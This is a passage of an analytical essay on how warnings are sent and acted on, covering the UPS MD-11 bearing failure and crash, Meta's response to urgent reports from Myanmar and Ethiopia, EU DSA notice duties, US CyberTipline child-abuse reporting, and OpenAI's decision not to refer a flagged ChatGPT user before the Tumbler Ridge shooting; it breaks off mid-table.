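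Boeing's 2007 argument also assumed an inspection every 30 months, but UPS scheduled its general and detailed visual inspections every 72 months. AVweb reports that the last ones on the accident aircraft took place in 2021, four years before the crash. Mechanics also completed a lubrication task on the aircraft in October 2025, the month before the crash. If they had been told to look for a protruding race while greasing, they might have caught the fault, provided the race had already split and was visible.

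UPS witnesses said they would have taken Boeing's letters more seriously if they had known about the lugs. David Springer, UPS's senior director of engineering, said the letters made the problem sound "almost benign". The witnesses' claim is plausible, because a cracked lug is a much more obvious reason to worry about losing an engine than a worn bearing. But UPS could be expected to say this after the crash, and it did not depend entirely on Boeing for information, since one of the failures reported after the 2008 letter was on a UPS aircraft.

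### The crash and the grounding

Flight 2976 was taking off for Hawaii at about 5:14 p.m. when its left engine and pylon broke off, just as the nose lifted. The engine passed over the fuselage. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet and stayed in the air for 22 seconds before hitting industrial buildings beyond the runway.

Investigators found the race in two pieces in the wreckage, with both lugs broken. According to the NTSB, fatigue cracks had started around the entire edge of the groove and made up about 75% of the race's fracture surface. Metal fatigue develops under repeated loads, so the race had been weakening before takeoff, but the NTSB has not said when the cracks began.

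UPS grounded its MD-11s three days after the crash, and the FAA grounded all MD-11s in the United States the next day, according to KVIA. The FAA's emergency directives also covered DC-10s, according to Airways. FreightWaves' *Part that broke in UPS cargo jet crash had history of failure* reports that more than 60 cargo jets stopped flying. Airlines could not fly the aircraft again until they had completed FAA-approved inspections and repairs.

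When UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s, it found broken races on three. FedEx resumed MD-11 flights in May 2026, after the FAA approved a plan for more frequent inspections and regular replacement of the bearings. UPS retired its MD-11 fleet.

### Relying on someone else's assessment

Several organisations knew something about the bearing and none of them stopped the aircraft from flying, which looks like diffusion of responsibility. Guzzetti came close to that view when he told Insurance Journal that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor all contributed and that safety is a shared responsibility.

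But diffusion of responsibility requires people to think that something needs doing and to hope that somebody else will do it. The students in the seizure experiment could hear a man choking, whereas nobody who handled the bearing reports seems to have believed that an engine might come off. Boeing had examined the question, and the others accepted its answer.

| Organisation | What it could have done | What it relied on |
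|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Issue a service bulletin, or put the bearing check in the approved schedule | Its analysis that one lug would hold, and mechanics finding broken bearings |
| FAA | Order inspections | Boeing's safety reviews and data |
| UPS | Require the check, or replace the old bearings | Boeing's statements that the fault was not dangerous and inspections were sufficient |
| ST Engineering | Report damage that its mechanics noticed | UPS's instructions on what to look for |

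Naming one organisation to take charge, the usual remedy for diffused responsibility, would not have solved this problem, because Boeing was already responsible for judging whether the design was safe. It judged wrongly, and its conclusion gave everyone else a reason to do less.

The reliance was also circular. Boeing considered a broken bearing tolerable partly because mechanics would find it, and UPS saw no need to add the bearing check because of Boeing's view. If Hentz's account is right, the mechanics were looking only for corrosion because UPS had asked only for that, so Boeing's reassurance had helped to remove the safeguard Boeing was counting on.

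At the hearing, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged they had misunderstood the risk. Violette said the FAA had expected that if one lug broke, the break would be obvious and the other lug would keep carrying the load. This reasoning relied on redundancy, but the two lugs held a single bearing, so when the bearing broke, it put both at risk. Sending an alert to several people has the same weakness when they all ignore it for the same reason.

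Boeing staff also conceded that the bearing should have counted as a principal structural element, a part whose failure could be catastrophic, according to The STAT Trade Times. The lugs did have that status. An FAA witness agreed with Boeing's staff in testimony quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, reasoning that a broken bearing can make the lugs more prone to fatigue, though it does not break them directly.

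Diffusion of responsibility may still explain some of the missing reports. An airline that had told Boeing about a broken bearing could easily have assumed that Boeing would tell the FAA, though no witness seems to have given that as a reason.

### Would a duty to inspect have helped?

The FAA was unlikely to order inspections as long as Boeing classified the fault as harmless, since airworthiness directives are for unsafe conditions. Boeing or UPS could still have made the visual check for a protruding race mandatory without calling the fault dangerous. The check needed no new equipment.

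A compulsory check would have saved Flight 2976 only if the bearing race had already split when mechanics looked. They last inspected the mount closely in October 2021, and the race may have split after that. Inspectors found three broken races on other UPS aircraft after the crash, which suggests that a compulsory check would have found something. But some of those races may also have broken after their last routine inspection, and the inspectors probably looked harder after a fatal crash than they would have on an ordinary visit.

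If mechanics had found the broken race, they would probably have replaced it, whatever Boeing thought of the danger. Operators dealt with the ten earlier failures before any of those aircraft lost an engine. So a duty to inspect can protect an individual aircraft even when everyone underestimates the hazard. It does less for the rest of the fleet, because a mechanic who considers a broken race routine wear may replace it with another of the old design and never report it.

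UPS already had one binding duty that might have helped. Because the lugs were principal structural elements, airlines had to inspect them with methods more advanced than a visual check after a set number of flights, originally 19,900. In 2014, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to raise the limit to 29,260 flights, which let airlines combine the inspection with other major maintenance and keep aircraft out of service for less time. Boeing supported its request with a calculation of fatigue life from the aircraft's original certification. An FAA witness said the agency relies on the applicant for such data.

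The bearings had been failing much earlier than that. In AVweb's *Guest Post*, Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who once worked at Boeing, lists five failures between 2002 and 2009. They occurred after 6,058 to 13,650 flights, all before even the original limit. At the hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures" before extending the limit.

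The accident aircraft had made 21,043 flights. Under the old limit, its lugs would have been due for inspection at least 1,143 flights before the crash, or nearly two years earlier at the aircraft's average of about 620 flights a year over its 34 years. Under the new limit, the inspection was still more than 8,000 flights away. The earlier inspection could have prevented the crash only if the lugs had begun to crack by then, which the NTSB has not established.

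Boeing's misjudgement therefore weakened the existing duty to inspect the lugs. The inspection was compulsory, but its deadline came from an analysis that did not account for how broken bearings could damage the lugs. More compulsory inspections based on the same assumptions could also have come too late.

Unnecessary inspections carry risk when mechanics must remove an engine to reach the part. In 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine on takeoff from Chicago, and 273 people died. The NTSB found that maintenance workers had damaged the aircraft by improperly using a forklift to reattach the engine. According to Guzzetti, they had removed the engine to inspect this same bearing. A regulator would need good evidence of danger before ordering such work across a fleet, and Boeing's safety review indicated no danger.

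Under the FAA's new terms, airlines that still fly the MD-11 must replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, whether or not anyone has noticed a crack. That is about two-thirds of the number of flights that the aircraft with the cracked lug had made by September 2007.

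## Urgent reports to Facebook and Meta from Myanmar and Ethiopia

Boeing knew more about the MD-11's bearings than the airlines it wrote to, but in Myanmar and Ethiopia, local people often recognised a dangerous post before Facebook did. They could warn the company but could not remove posts themselves, and the company had no clear duty to answer them.

### The Messenger warnings in Myanmar

In early September 2017, two chain messages spread across Myanmar through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One told Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and the other told Muslims the reverse. The army had just begun a campaign that drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

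Local groups e-mailed Facebook about the messages on Saturday 9 September. By then the messages had been circulating for three days, according to an open letter from Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. People who received them could not flag them because Messenger had no reporting function in Myanmar. The warning reached Zuckerberg more than four days after the messages began to spread. The messages reached thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and set off at least three violent incidents, though without bloodshed.

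In a 2018 interview with the news site Vox, Zuckerberg seemed to credit Facebook's "systems" with finding and stopping the messages, according to BuzzFeed. Six groups replied in the open letter of 5 April: "We believe your system, in this case, was us". They had no Burmese-speaking contact at Facebook and no way to mark a report as urgent. They thought the e-mail had worked only because one of them spoke confident English and knew senior staff.

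BuzzFeed reported that the groups had tried in vain for days to get Facebook to act. The dates in the letter suggest a shorter wait, perhaps little more than a day between the e-mail and Zuckerberg hearing about it. Most of the delay came before the groups contacted Facebook, and a reporting button might have shortened it. Seven months later, Facebook still had not told the groups what had happened or what it had changed. Zuckerberg replied the day after the letter, apologised for misspeaking and listed improvements, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* (2018).

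The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which published its detailed findings in September 2018, used Facebook's ordinary reporting tool four times to report a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Some of the comments called for the person's death. Facebook replied to each report that the post did not break its rules. The investigators then wrote to an official Facebook e-mail address and got no answer. The post came down several weeks later, after a contact at the company helped. Facebook had acknowledged all four reports and made a decision on each, so the failure was one of judgement.

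Facebook also commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. When it published the assessment in November 2018, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. It also released figures on the hate speech it had acted on in Myanmar, which leave out posts that nobody found. Facebook had relied heavily on reports from users, finding only 13% of this hate speech itself in the last quarter of 2017, but the share rose to 63% by the third quarter of 2018.

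### How the trusted partner channel was meant to work

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, also runs a more formal channel for outside groups, called the trusted partner programme. *Safety at Stake* (2023) is the most detailed review of the programme. It was published by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and joined the programme in 2018. By February 2023, the programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries, all unpaid.

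Meta described the process to Internews. A partner sends a report through a dedicated channel and receives an automatic acknowledgement. An escalations team that works around the clock then ranks the report, giving top priority to any risk of imminent harm. The team calls in a native speaker if the post is not in English, and specialists if the rules are unclear. Once they agree on what to do, Meta acts and tells the partner. Meta said it generally expected the process to take one to five days.

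Meta relies on partners for some decisions. Under its policy on harmful misinformation, for example, partners use their local knowledge to judge whether a claim is false and could soon get somebody hurt. Meta keeps the authority to remove the post.

The process covers nearly every step of a notification chain, but a partner cannot enforce any of it. Meta would not tell Internews whether it had internal targets for response times. One partner recalled Meta staff describing access to the channel as a "privilege".

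### Response times in Ukraine, Ethiopia and elsewhere

Internews gathered accounts from 24 partners, just over 5% of the total. Almost all had waited more than a month for some responses, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews itself waited 232 days for an answer about posts it considered incitement against LGBT people, and Meta then decided the posts broke no rules. Almost every partner had also sent reports that received only the automatic acknowledgement.

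Ukrainian partners were the exception, typically hearing back within 24 to 72 hours after Russia's invasion in 2022. Ethiopian partners regularly waited weeks or months during the Tigray war, which Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) fought from 2020 to 2022. Both groups sent similar reports through the same channel. Meta could evidently respond quickly when it assigned enough people to a country, so staffing and priorities probably explain the Ethiopian delays better than the design of the process does.

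Every partner Internews interviewed who had used the channel had reported what they believed was imminent harm at least once. Internews found that Meta had neither designed nor staffed it for emergencies, five years after the Myanmar groups had complained about the same gap. Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had also urged social media companies to create rapid channels for Ethiopian groups.

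Some partners got around the delays by messaging Meta employees they knew on WhatsApp or Signal. One partner's results improved dramatically when a new employee took responsibility for their country and began following up on reports inside the company. Giving an alert to one identifiable person seems to have helped, as it does in on-call paging, but Meta had no backup for that person. After reading about layoffs at Meta, another partner considered writing to ask Zuckerberg not to fire their contact.

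Faster responses would not have solved every problem. One partner warned Meta that posts falsely calling a man a member of the terrorist group ISIS were dangerous. Meta replied that the posts did not break its rules. It removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news article about the killing. The partner's account does not establish that the posts led to the man's death, but Meta had received the kind of local warning it had created the programme to get.

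Meta replied that such a small sample did not represent the programme fully or accurately. It blamed the pandemic for poor service from 2019 to 2021 and said that data protection law prevented it from sharing what it had done about other users' accounts. Internews pointed out that it had asked only for overall response rates and average times. Meta's objection to the sample is partly fair, because Internews recruited partners it already knew, and dissatisfied ones may have been more willing to take part. But Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review.

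Meta has since released some of the missing figures in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, updated in February 2025.

| Measure | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent for further policy review | Over 40 | Over 600 |

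A median of about a day is compatible with some waits of several months, because the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. In 2022, almost a third of cases took more than five days. One partner told Internews that most of its reports got an answer within five days, but about a fifth waited weeks or got no answer.

The share of late cases fell, but the number of reports quadrupled. If late cases contained as many items on average as other cases, the number of items handled late rose from about 3,700 to about 9,300. Meta's measures do not include how often it removed what partners reported. Its regional figures cover areas as large as Africa, so they cannot show whether service in Ethiopia improved.

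Meta published the figures because of a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions. In May 2023, a user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell in Haiti, with a call for a lynching. A trusted partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board agreed that the video broke the rules against incitement, but concluded that after such a delay Meta should have left it up because it was newsworthy. By that reasoning, removing a video late can be worse than leaving it up, because it removes a record of events when there is little harm left to prevent.

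### The court case over Meareg Amare's death

A lawsuit in Kenya may settle whether Facebook had a legal duty to act on dangerous posts in Ethiopia. The case concerns Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF. According to Gathimba, some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

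His son, Abrham Meareg, filed the case in December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who says that false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They sued in Kenya because a contractor, Sama, moderated Facebook posts for much of the region from Nairobi.

The petitioners allege that Facebook failed to remove dangerous posts. Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, an update from a non-profit supporting the case, says that Facebook ignored Abrham's pleas to take down posts containing his father's photograph and address. The petitioners also allege that Facebook's recommendation software promoted hateful posts because they kept people's attention. If so, Facebook was helping to spread the kind of posts that people were reporting to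 it. The petitioners want Meta to demote incitement, employ enough moderators who speak the relevant languages, and apologise. They also want two funds for victims totalling £1.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Most of the argument so far has been about whether a Kenyan court can hear them. Meta argued that it had no employees in Kenya, that its terms of service required users to sue in the United States, and that the dispute was really about a contract. It also argued that the alleged abuses took place in Ethiopia, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024).

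In April 2025, a High Court judge refused to strike out the case. The High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) holds that the court has jurisdiction because the petition concerns fundamental rights and what moderators based in Kenya did or failed to do. The judge also sent the case to the Chief Justice so that it could be heard by at least three judges, who will have to consider how far a social media company is accountable for what its users post. The judge did not decide whether Facebook had ignored any reports, whether the posts had led to the murder, or whether Meta owed anyone compensation.

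Meta took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. Around July 2026, Foxglove reported that a hearing had taken place in Nairobi and said it expected a result within months. Almost four years into the case, the High Court was due to hear the parties again on 12 November 2026, when Meta would oppose the petitioners' request to add new evidence, according to Gathimba.

### What a notice does under EU law

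The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already imposes some of the duties that the petitioners want the Kenyan court to recognise. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. Four of its articles give warnings legal consequences.

| Article | What triggers it | What the company must do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Knowledge of illegal content | Remove or block it, or lose protection from liability | "Expeditiously" |
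| 16 | A notice from anyone about allegedly illegal content | Make a decision and tell the sender | In a "timely" manner |
| 18 | Information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Inform the police or judicial authorities | "Promptly" |
| 22 | A notice from an approved trusted flagger | Give it priority and make a decision | "Without undue delay" |

Under Article 6, a company that stores what users post is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Once it knows, it must act or it loses that protection. Even then, a claimant would still have to show that the company was liable under national law.

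Article 16 sets out how a notice can create that knowledge. Senders must explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. They must also give their name and e-mail address, unless they are reporting child sexual abuse. The notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A precise notice is therefore more powerful than a vague one, because a company that ignores it takes on a legal risk.

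A trusted flagger under Article 22 of the DSA is an organisation with expertise in finding a particular kind of illegal content. Meta chose its own trusted partners, whereas a national regulator approves trusted flaggers and checks that they are independent of the platforms. Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year on how many notices they sent and what the companies did about them. Meta refused to give Internews comparable information. A regulator can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

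Even so, neither Article 16 nor Article 22 requires a company to remove whatever someone reports. The company must consider the notice and reach a decision, but it can decide that the post is legal. None of the four articles sets a deadline in hours or days, so what counts as undue delay is open to dispute.

The DSA protects users in the EU, so it could not have helped Professor Meareg. Similar laws elsewhere would not have covered every case. The trusted flagger rules generally exclude private messaging, which is how the Myanmar chain letters spread. An explicit call to kill a named person would probably meet the test in Article 16, but a false claim that someone belongs to an armed group might not, because a moderator would need local knowledge to see that it was false or dangerous.

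A duty like the one in Article 18 also assumes that the police will protect the person at risk. In Myanmar the army was attacking the Rohingya, and in Ethiopia the government was fighting a civil war, so a report to the authorities there could have been useless or put somebody in more danger. Chatbot companies also face the question of whether the police will protect the person at risk when they decide whether to refer a user to them.

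### The risk of removing lawful posts

Penalties for inaction can make a company too willing to remove posts. It may be sued or fined for leaving up an illegal post that someone has reported, but if it removes a lawful one, usually only the author complains. A company that is unsure about a post therefore has a reason to delete it, and it may have to decide on thousands of posts a day. These deletions can silence people who are documenting violence as well as those encouraging it.

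France's Constitutional Council accepted this argument in June 2020, when it struck down the main parts of a law against online hate. The law would have required platforms to remove certain clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a user's report or face a heavy fine. The Council found that this would encourage companies to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was clearly illegal. The DSA's vaguer deadlines reduce that pressure, but they make it harder to prove that a company was too slow.

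The DSA has other safeguards. A company that removes a post must give its author reasons, and on most platforms the author can appeal to the company and then to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Platforms must suspend handling notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones, and a regulator can withdraw a trusted flagger's status. The DSA also bars governments from requiring companies to monitor everything their users post.

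Most of these safeguards help only after the company has acted. An author who wins an appeal weeks later gets the post back, but by then a warning about an attack or a video of a protest may have lost its value. The safeguards also depend on authors choosing to appeal.

The duty to respond and the right to appeal are of little use if people cannot find the form. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content, and that their appeals systems did not let users properly explain why they disagreed with a decision. Meta denied breaking the law.

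## Child abuse reports that must be sent but need not be investigated

Facebook had no clear duty to answer the warnings it received from Myanmar and Ethiopia. But US law requires its parent company, Meta, like any other online company, to report apparent child sexual abuse that it learns of on its service. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation, has run since 1998. NCMEC passes them to law enforcement agencies, which can decide whether to investigate.

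The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of them, and Meta sent nearly 11 million. Some reports lead police to children who are being abused, but investigators say they receive so many useless ones that they struggle to find the urgent cases.

### Who has a duty and who has discretion

The duty to report comes from section 2258A of the federal criminal code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*. It originally covered abuse images. In May 2024, U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (the REPORT Act) added child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child over the internet for sex.

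| Party | Must | Free to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Report apparent offences "as soon as reasonably possible" after learning of them, and keep the reported material for a year | Whether to search for offences, whether to report abuse images that someone may be about to make or share, and what details to include |
| NCMEC | Make every company's report available to at least one law enforcement agency | How to sort and label reports |
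| Police | Keep reports confidential, with some exceptions | Whether to investigate, and in what order |

The law lets companies choose whether to search their users' files, partly for constitutional reasons. If Congress required the scans, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and the limits on police searches would then apply.

The contents of a report are at the company's "sole discretion", so a report with no username, location or image can satisfy the law. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Before the REPORT Act, the maximum for a first failure was $150,000. The section that sets these fines has none for a useless report. A neighbouring section, as published by Counsel Stack, protects companies from lawsuits and criminal charges over their reporting unless they acted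 maliciously, recklessly or with intentional misconduct.

Congress has considered protecting police discretion too. Most US reports go to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are federally supported groups of state and local investigators. A Senate bill to renew their funding included limited protection from liability for decisions about which cases to prioritize, according to PolicySoup's *S. 539 (119th) Bill Overview*. The funding renewal became law in 2025 and runs to 2028, according to RAINN's *PROTECT Our Children Reauthorization Act of 2025*.

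### How a report reaches an investigator

Many companies detect abuse images with hashes, strings of characters that identify files. Software compares the hash of each uploaded file with those of known abuse images, and the company can report a match automatically. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12 million hashes with 78 companies.

NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is. Its staff and software separate new images from copies and label files with details such as the child's approximate age and whether the abuse was violent. NCMEC calls a report a referral if it contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, the images and a possible location. It calls a report informational if it contains too little, or if the image has circulated widely and many people have already reported it. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads from outside the United States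 and 9% uploads from within it. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400.

Investigators have to rank the rest themselves. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this works. According to Newser, the researchers interviewed 66 people, including police, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms. Their summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (Stanford Internet Observatory), calls the CyberTipline "enormously valuable" but concludes that police cannot accurately prioritise its reports. Many companies sent too little information, and NCMEC had been slow to introduce technology that would help police sort the reports.

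Some reports were false alarms, and others concerned widely shared memes. The researchers proposed that companies label memes clearly so that police could set those reports aside. Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because reports about two people who shared the same image can look identical even if one of them is also abusing a child, which an officer may discover only by investigating.

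NCMEC's technology was still a problem in January 2026. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC told her it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting systems, which would take several years.

### Why police may need a warrant to open a file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files, but it does not restrict private companies. If a company employee has already opened a file and seen abuse, an officer who opens the same file learns nothing new, so courts generally don't require a warrant. If only software has flagged the file, the officer may be the first person to look at it, and opening it can count as a new search.

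A federal appeals court took this view in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four e-mail attachments to known abuse images, and an officer opened them without a warrant. No Google employee had opened them first. The court ruled the search unconstitutional and overturned the conviction. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Miller* (2020) because it considered a hash match reliable enough to show what the file contained. The rule therefore depends partly on where the case arises.

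An officer who needs a warrant must write an application and wait for a judge before finding out whether the file shows a crime. A company could avoid this delay by having an employee check each file, but that costs money and exposes more people to disturbing images.

A report may also contain too little to justify a warrant. Meta (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its reports had not adequately explained why it thought some users who claimed to be adults were children. As a result, police could not get warrants for the users' records. Meta has since added profile text and at least 30 messages to reports based on text.

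### What the yearly totals count

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. Much of the fall came from a change in counting. NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle reports about a single viral event, while keeping the information on every user involved (NCMEC, 2025). Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-safety technology, gives an adjusted figure of 29.2 million separate incidents for 2024, which would make the fall about a fifth. NCMEC attributes the rest to fewer submissions from some companies and to end-to-end encryption, which can prevent a company from seeing what its users send.

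The small rise in 2025 is also misleading. The total of 21.3 million includes almost 1.1 million reports that Amazon later withdrew as false positives. Without them, the total would be about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 figure.

New legal duties increased reports in some categories. Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the later figure more realistic because companies now have to report trafficking. The increase does not measure how much trafficking itself grew.

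The published figures also don't give an exact share of reports that police could use. NCMEC's 2025 counts of more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports add up to more than the total it received. More than 10% of company reports had too little information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC could not send them to a specific local agency.

Even a report with a location may not help police. Police gave feedback on some Snapchat reports and judged more than 80% of those unusable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The share among all Snapchat reports could be lower, because officers may be more likely to comment on bad ones.

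### Amazon's million reports

Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of them concerned images made by AI. Amazon had been scanning public web data for known abuse images before training its models on the data.

The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. When NCMEC released figures for the first half of 2025, news coverage described a flood of AI-made abuse images. Pfefferkorn says that Amazon had sent at least 78% of the reports behind those figures. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg reported in January 2026 what Amazon was doing. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had not included the files or their hashes.

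Most of the images Amazon reported were not abuse material. The company had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches so that it would not miss anything. Amazon (2026) told the Senate committee that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports, about one in 250, and it withdrew the rest.

The remaining 400,000 or so AI-related reports are still a large increase on 2024. In about 182,000 of them, users had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Another 133,000 did not contain enough information to show how AI was involved.

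### "Junk" reports and the companies' replies

Investigators made similar complaints about Meta during New Mexico's 2026 trial against the company. One agent testified that the number of reports from Meta to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*. Many lacked essential images or text, or did not describe a crime. Officers suspected that Meta's software was flagging too much so that the company could avoid penalties. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law.

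In March 2026, NCMEC sent Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate committee, a list of problems at eight companies. NCMEC said that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation and that only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included a location. It also found that Meta had failed on 11 occasions to escalate signs that a child was suicidal, and that the gaming platform Roblox rarely reported groups that push children to harm themselves.

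Meta acknowledged that expanding its scanning on Instagram had produced a surge of duplicates in mid-2025, and said it had fixed the problem. It blamed NCMEC for part of the overload. In September 2025, the two organisations introduced a category for lower-priority sexual messages, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the task forces' main queues. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway, and Meta said correcting the error reduced reports that were not about abuse images by about 45%. The error could not explain complaints about reports from before September.

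By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon had introduced human review of matches from public web data, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had resubmitted its old reports with more user information, and Grindr had promised to resend about 54,000 reports with locations. NCMEC had already raised some of these problems with the companies, and it credited Grassley's inquiry for the changes. Public pressure from a senator seems to have brought about changes that NCMEC could not, because NCMEC has no power to demand better reports.

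### What the reports have achieved

The CyberTipline has value despite its false alarms. NCMEC says that more than 275 children shown in AI-made abuse images were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. In 2025, NCMEC also received more than 800 enticement reports in which an offender had travelled to meet a child. Police could easily have missed cases like these if companies had reported only what they were certain about.

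The REPORT Act also gave police more time by requiring companies to preserve reported material for a year, up from 90 days, and allowing them to keep it longer. Under the old rule, an officer who reached a report after five months might have found that the evidence was gone. The longer period makes a backlog less damaging but does not shorten it.

### Penalties for senders and capacity for receivers

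A company that is unsure about an image has good reason to report it. Reporting takes the company little effort, and legal immunity covers most honest mistakes, while failing to report could lead to a large fine. The police bear most of the burden of a useless report.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a police unit can examine 1,000 reports a month and receives 1,000, of which 100 would lead it to a child in danger. Companies then send 1,000 more, of which 10 would lead it to another child in danger. If the officers cannot tell the reports apart and pick 1,000 at random, they will find on average 55 of the 110 children, down from 100. Alert fatigue could make this worse, but the loss occurs even if every officer stays attentive.

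It is hard to tell how much of the real increase comes from fines. The law punishes only knowing and wilful failures, so a company that overlooks a doubtful image in good faith should be safe. The REPORT Act raised the fines and widened the duty to report at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Amazon also chose to scan its training data and to flag doubtful matches, neither of which the law required.

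Congress could set the minimum information a report must contain, or require a person to check doubtful matches before a company sends them. A human check would have stopped most of Amazon's false positives, but it could delay urgent reports if companies hired too few reviewers. Requiring police to investigate every report would be unrealistic without far more officers, since NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to US states in 2025, about 5,200 a day. Proposals to make chatbot companies report threats of violence would also need to provide for someone to assess the reports.

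## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse, but lets them decide whether to report a user's apparent plan to shoot people. In June 2025, OpenAI had to make that decision about a ChatGPT user whose conversations about gun violence its software had flagged. Some of the employees who knew about the conversations wanted to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI closed her account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia.

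### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of these events. Most of the detail about its internal debate comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and from lawsuits in which the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove their claims.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the Journal's report. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the policies but did not refer her to the police because it had not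 identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its referral threshold, the stated level of risk above which a company passes a case to an outside authority.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. In February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. At her former school, she killed an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, then killed herself. Nine people died, including Van Rootselaar, but published counts differ. Christian (2026), writing within weeks of the attack, counted eight dead including the shooter, and figures for the wounded range from about two dozen to 27.

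The table sets out the three versions of what happened inside OpenAI. The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force.

| Step | OpenAI's account | The Journal's report | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software detected the account in June 2025 | The user described gun violence over several days | Software flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
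| Review | Reviewers assessed both a ban and a referral | About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged managers to contact police | A specialist team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP |
| Decision | The case did not meet the referral threshold | Managers decided against telling the police | Leaders overruled the team to protect the company |

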